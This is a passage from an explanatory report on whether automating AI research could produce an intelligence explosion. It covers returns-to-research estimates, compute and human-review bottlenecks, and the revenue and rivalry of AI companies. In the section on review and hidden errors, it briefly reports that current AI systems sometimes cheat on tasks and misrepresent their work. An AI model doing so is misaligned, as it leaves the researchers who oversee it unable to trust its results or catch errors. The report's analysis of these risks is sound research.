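where θ′ is a new constant. If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive, and software grows faster the better it gets. This is the same as saying that r is greater than 1. If r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant. If r is below 1, software keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives the same threshold in a model that separates returns from more efficient AI from returns from more capable AI. Whichever of them is binding has to exceed 1.

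### Two worked cases

After full automation, each doubling of software takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before it. If λ = 1, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last when β = 0.8 (r = 1.25), and 1.19 times as long when β = 1.25 (r = 0.8).

| Doubling | r = 1.25 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6 months | 6 months |
| 5th | 3.4 months | 12 months |
| 10th | 1.7 months | 29 months |
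| 20th | 13 days | 13 years |
| All 20 together | 43 months | 82 years |

In the first case the times shrink so steadily that even an endless series of doublings has a finite total:

6 / (1 − 0.87) ≈ 46 months.

In the second case the total has no limit. But a loop with r below 1 still makes progress much faster. If research effort stayed fixed instead of growing with the software, the fifth doubling would take 16 years instead of 12 months. Full automation could also raise research effort sharply on the first day, because a company could run far more AI researchers than it had staff. Progress would jump and then gradually slow.

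Two fields with the same r can also accelerate at very different speeds, because the ratio of λ to β determines only whether growth accelerates. The speed depends on the difference between them. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.4, r is again 1.25, but each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last and the total comes to about 90 months.

### Why the first case breaks down before infinity

Taken literally, the first case produces infinitely good software in month 46. That is impossible, because a fixed set of chips can carry out only so many operations a second, and every useful answer requires some operations. The growth law doesn't include this limit, so it must become inaccurate at some point, but the law can't be used to predict when.

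Time is likely to become a problem earlier. The 40th doubling would take about 20 hours, which is less than many experiments take. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on recursive self-improvement, points out that a larger gain in one generation of AI does not necessarily make the next generation arrive sooner. Adding a thousand AI researchers does not shorten a three-week training run unless one of them finds a way to speed it up.

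*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) traces this problem to the term R^λ. Even when λ is small, the growth law allows arbitrarily fast progress if *R* is large enough. Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, gives the example of engineers trying to make a factory produce robots more cheaply. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, and some of these steps have to follow others.

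He therefore adds a further quantity, parallelization technology, which is whatever lets many researchers work usefully at the same time. A simulator that can test several factory designs at once is an example, and so is software that coordinates a team of AI agents. What happens when r exceeds 1 then depends on how fast this technology improves:

- If it keeps up with the number of AI researchers, the growth law's result still holds.
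- If it improves faster than technology in general but more slowly than the number of researchers, growth still explodes, but later.
- If it improves only fast enough to support steady growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it climb indefinitely.

In Trammell's model, r must still be greater than 1 for an explosion if other inputs stay fixed, but that is no longer sufficient. He expects automating research will probably still produce a technological explosion, and he notes that AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with everything the others know. At present, however, copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a hundred of them bring less variety than a hundred people.

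The first case can matter a great deal even if it breaks down early. It reaches ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, in 35 months. If every doubling took six months, the improvement over the same period would be about 56-fold.

### How large is r?

Erdil and colleagues estimated r for five kinds of software, including SAT solvers and linear programming. A SAT solver checks whether a long list of logical conditions can all be true together. Linear programming finds the best plan, such as the cheapest delivery schedule, within fixed limits.

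| Field | Estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | standard error of 0.15 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |

Four of the five estimates are above 1, but only the interval for SAT solvers excludes 1. The estimate for chess is below 1, though not significantly, and it comes from by far the best data. Stockfish, an open-source chess program, has been improving since 2013 under a public testing system. Erdil and colleagues converted 255 measurements of its strength into savings in compute, and used the number of tests its contributors ran each day as the measure of research effort. For chess, they estimate λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48, so if chess programs did all their own research, each doubling would take only about 6 per cent longer than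 the last.

The other four estimates each use a single average rate of progress over several years and a count of people who had published papers on the subject. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, which summarises the results, says that frequent measurements of software research are rare. With one data point per field, the answer depends partly on what the researchers assume beforehand. Erdil and colleagues started from a very wide range centred on 1 and call their conclusions tentative.

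The estimate of r also depends on the method. A quick method is to divide the growth rate of software by the growth rate of research effort. For Stockfish this gives 55 per cent divided by 23 per cent, or 2.4. That is above the threshold and almost three times the more careful estimate, which is below it.

Other researchers have built on these numbers. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, uses a default r of 1.25, as in the first worked case, but allows for about a tenfold uncertainty in the parameter for how quickly ideas get harder to find. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth also concluded from the available estimates that the feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns.

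### What is wrong with the data?

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made new estimates for language models, the kind of software that matters most here. Counting published papers as research effort gave an r above 1, higher than for computer vision or reinforcement learning but also very uncertain. Their second method used OpenAI's own inputs from 2022 to 2025. Using continuous growth rates per year, they put software growth at 1.1, compute growth at 1.3 and staff growth at 0.85, and guessed that compute accounted for about two thirds of research input. The returns are then

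r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96.

One measure of effort puts r above the threshold and another puts it just below, but neither measure is good. Counting papers on language misses ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections in transformers, which drew heavily on computer vision. Counting OpenAI's staff and compute misses the academic research its employees read. Ho and Whitfill think that effort has probably grown more slowly in universities than in companies, so including it would raise r.

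Measures of software progress have problems too. Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for language models, so they had to assume this rate was constant, although reasoning models may have sped progress up. Erdil and colleagues point out that some innovations save more compute in large applications than in small ones. Part of the measured progress may therefore have come from growth in compute, and that part would disappear in a loop running on fixed compute.

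Researchers may also join a field because it is progressing quickly. The number of researchers and the field's progress would then rise together even if the newcomers contributed little. Erdil and colleagues could not find a way to separate this effect from the effect of researchers on progress.

Even the claim that ideas get harder to find, which gives β its value, has weaker support than its fame suggests. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues argued for it in 2020 with figures showing that the United States needed ever more researchers to keep productivity growing. Erdil and colleagues fitted the growth law to the same data and got an r of about 0.25, but they could not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. If it had none, the figures would be little help in estimating β. AI offers clearer individual examples of ideas being used up. *Efficiency vs Capability in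 the Intelligence Explosion* mentions that developers have already removed duplicated text from their training data and corrected the balance between model size and the amount of training data. Developers can't make those gains again, but these examples don't show how many easy gains remain.

The growth law may also not fit an intelligence explosion. Jones wrote it for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year, and here that number would grow by orders of magnitude. The law also treats better AI as a larger number of researchers. Ho and Whitfill object that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, would arguably have little impact on the world. If progress depends mainly on how clever each copy is, r could be much higher or lower than these estimates, because nobody has good data on how much more research a cleverer AI gets done.

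A reader on the forum LessWrong made a related complaint about *How quick and big*, a forecast based on parameters of this kind. The reader accepted that crude estimates can be useful when nothing better exists, but worried that people would mistake the formal presentation for evidence. The same warning applies to the worked cases, which show what follows from r = 1.25 or r = 0.8, because the data cannot yet distinguish between those two values.

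### When AI does only part of the research

Everything so far assumes that AI does all the research. While people still do some of it, the loop is weaker, because better software increases the supply of AI researchers but not of human ones. A simple way to include people is to write research effort as

R = (AI effort)^s × (human effort)^(1−s),

where *s* is the weight of the work that AI can do. If AI effort grows in proportion to *A* and the number of people stays the same, the growth rate of *A* is proportional to A^(sλ−β), and it rises only if s × r is greater than 1. With an r of 1.25, AI's weight has to be more than 0.8. At a weight of 0.5, with λ = 1 and β = 0.8, each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the last, although fully automated research would accelerate with the same parameters.

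Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI R&D in August 2026. People started and supervised all of that work, so the estimate does not measure *s* directly. But it is so far below 80 per cent that the loop was very unlikely to be sustaining itself by then, even if *r* is well above 1.

Progress at Anthropic could have accelerated because Claude's share of the work was rising quickly, whereas the formula holds *s* fixed. Each rise in *s* adds research effort, so progress can speed up for as long as AI keeps taking over new tasks, whatever the value of *r*. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* defines a software intelligence explosion by the long-run limit to exclude such temporary rises in the growth rate. METR's finding is therefore good evidence that the loop exists but weak evidence about whether it would keep accelerating on its own.

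AI may also take over the easiest parts of the work first. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent that helps to optimise an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples but can reach only the low-hanging ones. In their model, a new agent produces a burst of improvements that tails off once it has found all those it can. People then have to find the rest themselves or build a more capable agent. A company that measured only the burst would overestimate how much the agent adds to research over a year.

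The arithmetic for people also applies to compute if experiments need it and its supply is fixed, because that part of research effort then does not grow. Ho and Whitfill calculate that giving compute a weight of two thirds cuts the effective r to a third of its value, which puts all their estimates below 1. The size of this reduction depends on how well AI labour can substitute for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats this substitutability and the returns to research as separate conditions for an explosion.

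### Loops through the rest of the economy

An explosion is hardest to reach through software alone, because a software loop gets no help from better chips or larger budgets. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a growth model with several sectors that each do research. In its technological loop, progress in one sector speeds up research in others. For example, better software speeds up chip design, and better chips then run more AI researchers. In its economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth in the model becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if no single sector passes the threshold by itself.

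A simpler example with two sectors shows how this can happen. Suppose AI does all software research and 5 per cent of chip research, and that the amount of AI labour depends on the quality of both. Let r be 0.8 for software and 5 for chips. When AI labour doubles, software eventually gains 0.8 of a doubling and chips gain 0.05 × 5, or 0.25. Together they add 1.05 doublings to AI labour, slightly more than the original one, so growth accelerates, which neither sector's gain could have achieved alone.

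The economic loop lowers the threshold in a similar way. In Erdil and colleagues' model, machines do the research and part of output goes into building more machines. Growth explodes if r + α is greater than 1, where α is the percentage by which output rises when the stock of machines grows by 1 per cent. If α is 0.3, an r of just over 0.7 is enough. Trammell and Korinek conclude from their review of growth theory that machines that could produce everything, including more machines, would dramatically raise growth under a wide range of assumptions. Automating research would speed this up but might not cause it on its own.

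Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. In this simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of research in other sectors produced a singularity within six years. A singularity is the point at which a growth model's equations reach infinity, like month 46 in the first worked case. The six years are therefore better understood as a period in which growth becomes extremely fast and the model stops being reliable. The simulation assumes full automation of software research, which no company has achieved.

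Its calibration is open to the same objections as the estimates of r, since it needs numbers for how quickly ideas get harder to find in every sector. It is also open to Trammell's objection, made in July 2026, that the models economists and AI forecasters had used until then left out parallelization technology. Physical sectors also bring delays that software does not have. A better chip design adds no AI researchers until the chips are made and installed.

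Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks, meaning tasks that hold up everything else until AI can do them, do not overturn the result if AI takes over tasks fast enough. The speed of automation therefore matters as much as the returns to research. That speed depends partly on the loop itself, because AI that improves slowly will also be slow to learn the remaining tasks.

### Lossy self-improvement

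The AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI is improving AI but doubts that this will lead to runaway progress. In *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 essay in Interconnects, he says that recursive self-improvement relies on three assumptions: the loop is closed, each generation improves more than the last, and the loop keeps running without losing efficiency. He expects friction to undermine all three, so that progress looks "more linear than exponential" in hindsight.

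Lambert describes three kinds of friction. The first is that the research that AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, but a model with a lower error is not always more useful to people. The best researchers make many ideas work together. He estimates that in the later stages of training, more than 90 per cent of the difficulty lies in the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance. He also remembers the excitement during his doctorate, between 2017 and 2022, over AutoML systems, which searched automatically for better model designs but never changed his job.

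The second friction is that each extra agent adds less. A researcher gains a lot from running three or four agents at once, and some people can use 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Lambert thinks handing the planning to an AI does not solve this, because similar models tend to generate similar solutions. The third friction is organisational. Research leaders have to divide a limited budget between competing projects, and they are unlikely to let AI models spend billions of dollars' worth of compute without supervision. Lambert considers this a smaller obstacle but thinks better models will not remove it.

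A loop can accelerate despite friction. If agents always wasted half their effort, θ would be lower and every doubling would take longer, but r would not change, so the loop would still accelerate if r were above 1. Friction can prevent acceleration only if the losses grow as AI improves. Lambert's second friction fits this condition, since he says more agents and compute bring more loss and repetition. In the growth law, that means a low λ, or one that falls as *R* rises. His first friction resembles partial automation, which weakens the loop only until AI can do the remaining work.

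Lambert also cites the "complexity brake", Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's argument that progress in understanding intelligence makes further progress harder. The evidence in the passage he quotes is that the number of patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. This is poor evidence about research because, as Erdil and colleagues warn, patent numbers also depend on the law. Lambert's first-hand account of how hard it is to combine many improvements in one model is more persuasive, but it is a judgment about current methods and doesn't measure how the difficulty grows.

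His forecast is hard to check, partly because the same steady progress looks linear on a capability index and exponential on a chart of time horizons. The acceleration at Anthropic does not contradict his forecast, because he also expected 2026 to be "a huge step". Progress that kept accelerating after AI had taken over the routine work would count against it.

Lambert's second friction is easier to test. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. If 1,000 agents got little further than 100 because they repeated each other's work, Lambert would be right about current systems. Researchers could then improve the software that coordinates the agents and see whether adding more agents helped more than before. Ho and Whitfill suggest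 another experiment, in which researchers receive randomly chosen compute budgets, to find out how much progress people can make without more chips.

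## Could scarce computing power or human judgment hold the loop back?

Scarce computing power and human judgment probably both slow the loop already, but the evidence doesn't settle whether either could stop it from accelerating. AI can add a lot of research labour without adding chips, but the main attempt to measure how well labour can replace computing power produced two opposite results. Human judgment is a clear limit today because people still choose research directions and check results. It will remain a limit only if AI fails to learn those tasks or if progress keeps creating new ones for people to do.

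### Speeding up part of the work

Amdahl's law applies to a whole company's research as well as to one researcher's week. Suppose AI makes 90 per cent of research ten times faster and leaves the other 10 per cent alone. Work that used to take 100 days now takes 9 + 10 = 19 days:

speed-up = 1 / (0.9/10 + 0.1) ≈ 5.3.

The part that AI doesn't do now takes up more than half the time. Even if AI did its own part instantly, the work would still take 10 days, so the speed-up could never exceed tenfold. OpenAI similarly expects the tasks in its own research that are hardest to automate to take a growing share of people's effort and become the important bottlenecks.

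The ceiling of ten applies only while the human share stays at 10 per cent. If better AI cut that share to 5 per cent, the ceiling would rise to 20. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models this by assuming that each 1 per cent improvement in the technology shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by a fixed percentage.

Toner and colleagues describe a less favourable possibility, the "expanding pie". As AI takes over some research tasks, researchers find that further progress needs new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. People could then remain central even after AI had automated every task researchers do today. They suggest tracking whether researchers keep having to take on new, hard-to-automate tasks, which companies could start doing now.

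### Can labour replace compute?

A researcher with more time can sometimes work out an answer without running an experiment, or design one experiment that answers two questions. Economists measure how easily labour and compute can replace each other with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If compute becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to labour, a company that minimises its costs raises its ratio of compute to labour by σ per cent. When σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other. When it is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either limits output.

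A standard formula for research effort, giving labour *L* and compute *K* equal weight, is

effort = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

At σ = 1 it becomes the square root of K × L. The table gives the increase in effort when labour grows and compute does not:

| σ | Ten times the labour | 100 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times | none |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | none |
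| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 0 | no increase | no increase | 1 |

Small increases in labour reveal little about σ. Doubling labour raises effort by 41 per cent at σ = 1 and by 33 per cent at σ = 0.5, a difference too small to detect in a company's records. METR's finding that no bottleneck would stop further acceleration at Anthropic within a year therefore does not rule out a low ceiling later.

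Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five researchers from leading AI companies about a much larger change, in which each employee would be replaced by 30 digital copies thinking 30 times as fast, for 900 times as much labour. The interviews suggested that compute for experiments would probably become a bottleneck. By the formula above, 900 times the labour would raise research effort 30-fold at σ = 1 but not quite double it at σ = 0.5.

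### Two answers from the same data

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They point out that if σ is below 1 and compute is fixed, research effort has a ceiling no matter how many AI researchers a company runs. In that case, an *r* above 1 would not be enough for an explosion. Ideas would have to become easier to find as software improved, and if they did, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI.

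The data consist of 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies bought much more of it per employee. This large shift led to a baseline estimate of 2.58 for σ, which would make labour and compute strong substitutes.

The alternative version counts experiments instead of raw compute. It assumes that a useful experiment must grow with the largest training runs, which expanded faster than computing became cheaper. For example, if the price of computing falls to a tenth while the largest run grows a hundredfold, an experiment at 1 per cent of that run's size costs ten times as much as before. By this measure, experiments became more expensive relative to researchers, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on them, as people do with things they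 can't easily replace. The estimate of σ was −0.10, a value the formula doesn't allow, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, adding researchers without adding near-frontier experiments would contribute nothing.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they relied on a press report about OpenAI in 2024 to assume that every company, in every year, used a third as much compute for research as for training. The estimates would not change if that ratio was always wrong by the same factor, but both could be wrong if it shifted over the years. The alternative estimate could be badly wrong, because the assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant. The baseline estimate also depends on how compute prices are calculated. A different method lowered it to 0.89, just below the dividing line, although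 Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls these findings inconclusive. It also cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 10 per cent of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to final training runs and about 90 per cent to experiments. This split shows how much OpenAI values experiments at current prices, but not how well a million AI researchers could do without them. Companies could learn more by asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

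### Does better software depend on bigger computers?

Some new algorithms help large models much more than small ones, so software progress may itself depend on growing compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to explain an estimate from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed innovations from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it then needed to perform as well. Together, the innovations they tested made training less than 10 times more efficient. Including published estimates for innovations they could not test, the total gain was still less than 100-fold.

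They then trained transformers and LSTMs, an older type of language model, at a range of sizes. To reach a modest level of performance, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer. To reach a better level, it needed 29 times as much. Extending these trends to the training budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate

352 (LSTMs to early transformers) × 3.7 (a better balance of model size and data) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400.

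The two changes that depend on scale account for 88 per cent of the gain, measured logarithmically so that every doubling counts the same.

The extrapolation is long, since the largest model in the experiments had about 29 million parameters. The total still falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had also looked for this effect by fitting statistical models to published results, and concluded that new algorithms had barely changed how steeply performance improves with scale. Training both kinds of model side by side gives better evidence about transformers, but little evidence about progress since 2023 or about gains from better data and reinforcement learning, which Gundlach and colleagues did not test.

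If they are right, past progress is a poor guide to what a software loop could achieve on a fixed set of chips. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula C = min(A, T) × T, where *C* is capability, *A* is the quality of algorithms and *T* is training compute. Once *A* exceeds *T*, better algorithms add nothing until training compute increases. But they also suggest that developers may have found algorithms that suit large computers because they kept buying larger computers. An AI that had to improve itself on fixed compute could look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as university researchers with small budgets already do to some extent. That is plausible, but no frontier developer has had to try it.

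### Can AI make do with less compute?

The obvious way to save computing power is to run smaller experiments. Researchers already use trends across small models to predict how larger ones will perform, and Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, think more research could plausibly improve these predictions. However, the 3.7-fold gain from balancing model size and data came from correcting a mistaken prediction of this kind. An influential 2020 rule had set the amount of data too low, partly because it was based on experiments that were too small. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM would also have looked much smaller in a small-scale test.

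A single improvement in predicting large models' results from small experiments would not remove the limit set by computing power. If researchers can learn as much from an experiment at a thousandth of full size, they can run 1,000 times as many. But if experiments still have to grow with the largest models, computing power will again limit how many they can run, though that number would be higher than before. To avoid this, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

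AI can also save compute by choosing its experiments better. The best model on TasteVal needed less than half the chip time of the human experts. Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether more thinking saves more compute. They ran Claude Opus 5.0 at low, medium and maximum reasoning effort, and in a fourth setting where it could not sit idle during an experiment until it had written at least 200,000 tokens. The more the model wrote, the less chip time it needed to match the experts. This is direct evidence that AI labour can replace some compute, though the problems were small and most had quick, reliable scores.

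Results were less encouraging in a test where agents and people tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found cheap speedups at first but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars per run. Returns to human labour held up much better, at an estimated cost of about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed. The agents' result comes from a single run, and newer models or better-organised agents might do much better.

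The third way to save compute is to write faster code. Davidson and Eth of Forethought argue that more efficient algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs in the past and could keep doing so. Whether this helps depends on how the company uses the savings. Suppose better code halves the compute that any run needs, so the company can run twice as many experiments of the old kind. If it also trains a model that would previously have taken twice the compute, and its experiments have to grow in proportion, it can run no more useful experiments than before.

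AI systems that do research also need chips, which could otherwise run experiments. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The company evidently considers this a good use of chips, but the share probably started very low, so the growth doesn't show how much more compute OpenAI could usefully move from experiments to coding models.

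### Research taste, review and hidden errors

Scarce compute makes research taste more valuable. If agents can propose ten times as many experiments as the chips can run, somebody has to reject nine out of ten, and a poor choice takes compute away from a better idea. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, like Lambert, treats the division of compute between projects as internal politics, which is harder to automate than code.

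Review can become a bottleneck even if taste does not. Suppose an engineer spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week checking her colleagues' code. If their output grows eightfold and she checks it just as carefully, she will need 32 hours. AI can take over some of the checking, but the automated reviewer that Anthropic tested would have missed most of the bugs behind past incidents.

A company can always remove this bottleneck by checking less, at the risk of more hidden errors. OpenAI notes that a new idea improves a model only when many steps go right together, from designing the change to testing it and adding it to the main training run. If a project has ten steps and agents get each one right 95 per cent of the time, they get all ten right only about 60 per cent of the time. An error that produces a believable result can invalidate every experiment that builds on it, while one that crashes the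 program wastes a few hours.

AI makes such errors harder to catch. Chan and colleagues note that current systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. Participants in Toner and colleagues' workshop said in 2025 that researchers already had trouble fully understanding what AI produced. They expected faster research to leave less time for review. Serious failures can also stop work, as when OpenAI paused reinforcement learning in July 2026.

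### Is most progress routine?

Anthropic argues that AI's lack of research taste may not matter much. In its view, ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and most progress in between is incremental, with researchers making something bigger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. Claude is already good at that kind of work. Even if people kept choosing the directions, each person could steer far more research than before.

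Gundlach and colleagues' results are the best evidence against this. The switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72 per cent of the gain they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale, while most of the small improvements added less than 50 per cent each. They conclude that future progress may also depend on fundamentally new designs. If so, many agents making small improvements could miss most of the important advances.

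The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The transformer was a rare idea, but its advantage grew as developers trained larger models. Getting to those larger models took years of the routine work Anthropic describes. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, where much of the progress may be incremental. At Toner and colleagues' workshop, one company employee said he was using AI to generate about a thousand new practice environments for reinforcement learning, far more than he could have made himself.

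But routine gains can run out. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, no rewrite can more than double its speed. Some sceptics at the workshop objected more broadly that AI has automated the tasks that are easiest to describe and check, so rapid progress on them only means reaching the next obstacle sooner. Hyperdimensional cites a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that human-led research makes individual companies' algorithms about 400 per cent more efficient each year. Automation might raise this figure to 4,000 per cent, but Hyperdimensional considers that unlikely, because people may already be finding most of the practical gains. In that case the figure might be 800 per cent, or only 480.

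Anthropic also claims that its evidence implies "compounding acceleration" even if Claude never acquires good taste. Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation suggests that the effect was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. They estimate that a 1 per cent gain in software efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. With *r* at about 1, each extra point would have to make research at least 15 per cent more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. Claude's score rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Even if Anthropic's staff had become four times as productive over that period, their productivity would have risen by only 9 per cent per point. The gain per point is probably rising, however, and Chan and colleagues think newer systems are approaching the threshold.

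### Chips, energy and training time

The largest training runs can take three months or more, so a company that trained every model from scratch, one after another, could produce only about four generations a year. It could move faster by repeatedly improving the same model with further training, or by using more efficient algorithms to shorten the run instead of training a stronger model in the same time. Chan and colleagues consider both possible but don't know how much either could help.

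Hardware responds more slowly, because new chips take time to make and install. Anthropic lists chip manufacturing, the expansion of electricity grids and the speed of connections between chips as possible limits on progress. Local opposition is another possible limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite reports that, after such opposition, developers cancelled at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion worth over three years.

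The world's stock of AI computing power still grows about 3.3-fold a year, so even a strict compute bottleneck would make progress depend on the supply of chips rather than halt it. But if the largest training runs grew just as fast, developers could not use the extra chips to run more near-frontier experiments. A shortage of chips or electricity could also slow progress more than smaller training runs alone would. Gundlach and colleagues' results imply that developers would find fewer of the algorithms that show their full value only at large scale.

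## How do revenue and rivalry drive the loop?

Revenue pays for the chips that AI research needs, and rivalry puts any company that slows down alone at a disadvantage. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both said that AI development might have to slow down, while spending heavily on automating their own research. So far, rivals have matched each other's public models quickly enough that small leads disappear. That could change if AI did much more of the research.

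### From customers to chips

A better model attracts customers, and the company spends their payments on more chips. It uses some of those chips to serve customers and the rest to train models, run experiments and operate the agents that help its researchers. Investors supply more money before the revenue arrives. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, and Anthropic raised $65 billion in May at a valuation of $965 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

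Anthropic's revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to documents described in Fortune (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that it rose to $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $17 billion in the third, so quarterly growth slowed from 144 to 47 per cent. At the third quarter's pace, revenue would grow about 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 36-fold at the second quarter's. In the spring, Todd had wanted to see whether Anthropic would keep growing about tenfold a year or fall back towards OpenAI's three- to fourfold. The third quarter suggests that it was falling back, though a single quarter is weak evidence.

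A shortage of chips can slow growth as much as a shortage of customers. Todd had already doubted that Anthropic could find enough compute to sustain its growth in early 2026. After years of falling by about 30 per cent a year, the price of renting compute had risen by 30 per cent in four months, so the same budget bought 23 per cent less.

Anthropic had to rely partly on short-term compute contracts, which it said cost significantly more than its multi-year ones. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts also reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. Nolan suggests that competitors' lower prices may have been a cause. Rivalry can therefore weaken the loop as well as drive it, because companies bid against each other for chips and undercut each other's model prices.

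Anthropic's losses came mostly from non-cash charges, which did not reduce the money it had to pay for compute. The company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. But the third-quarter result included about $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations, and without them Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Most of its $23.3 billion net loss came from another non-cash charge, on notes that investors can convert into shares.

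Anthropic has committed about $895 billion, mostly to compute and infrastructure, and $70 billion of this is due within 12 months, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that this total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments.

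At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic would bring in $68 billion a year, slightly less than the payments due in the next 12 months. It also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, so it could make those payments. But the full $895 billion equals about 13 years of revenue at that rate, so Anthropic can only make the later payments if it becomes much larger.

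These contracts give Anthropic a strong reason to keep improving its models. It could pause training and still earn money from its existing models, but customers might leave for a better one while Anthropic still owed the payments. In an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the money at stake in AI a "trap", because it is very hard for civilisation to restrain such a valuable technology.

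### Using a model before selling it

A developer can use a new model in its own research before releasing it, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, while its competitors have to wait. The Rundown AI argues that this advantage could compound if the early model helps improve later models and research methods. Researchers who have learned how to assign work to the model also keep that experience after everyone else gets access.

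Heavy internal use of a model costs money even when the company owns it. OpenAI values its researchers' agent use at list prices, though the use costs much less than that when the company has spare chips. When chips are short, internal use reduces sales to outside customers, so the list price is a better guide to the true cost. A company will accept those lost sales if it expects faster research to be worth more.

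Releasing a model helps competitors, who can use it in their own research, train smaller models on its answers, or learn that a certain ability is possible. Developers therefore have reasons to keep their methods and their most capable models private for a while. But an unreleased model earns no revenue, so a company with large bills has more reason to use a model early than to withhold it for long.

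Commercial secrecy is hard to distinguish from caution. OpenAI hid the written reasoning of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, from users. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that this was mainly to keep the reasoning useful for monitoring and secondarily to prevent competitors from training on it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Anthropic said that it redacted METR's assessment to avoid helping other developers speed up. Both explanations are reasonable on safety grounds, but a company that cared only about its lead would have made the same decisions.

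Secrecy also has limits because staff change jobs. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, had worked on pretraining there and, before that, at OpenAI. New employees can know which approaches failed at their previous employer even if they bring no documents.

### Would a small lead grow?

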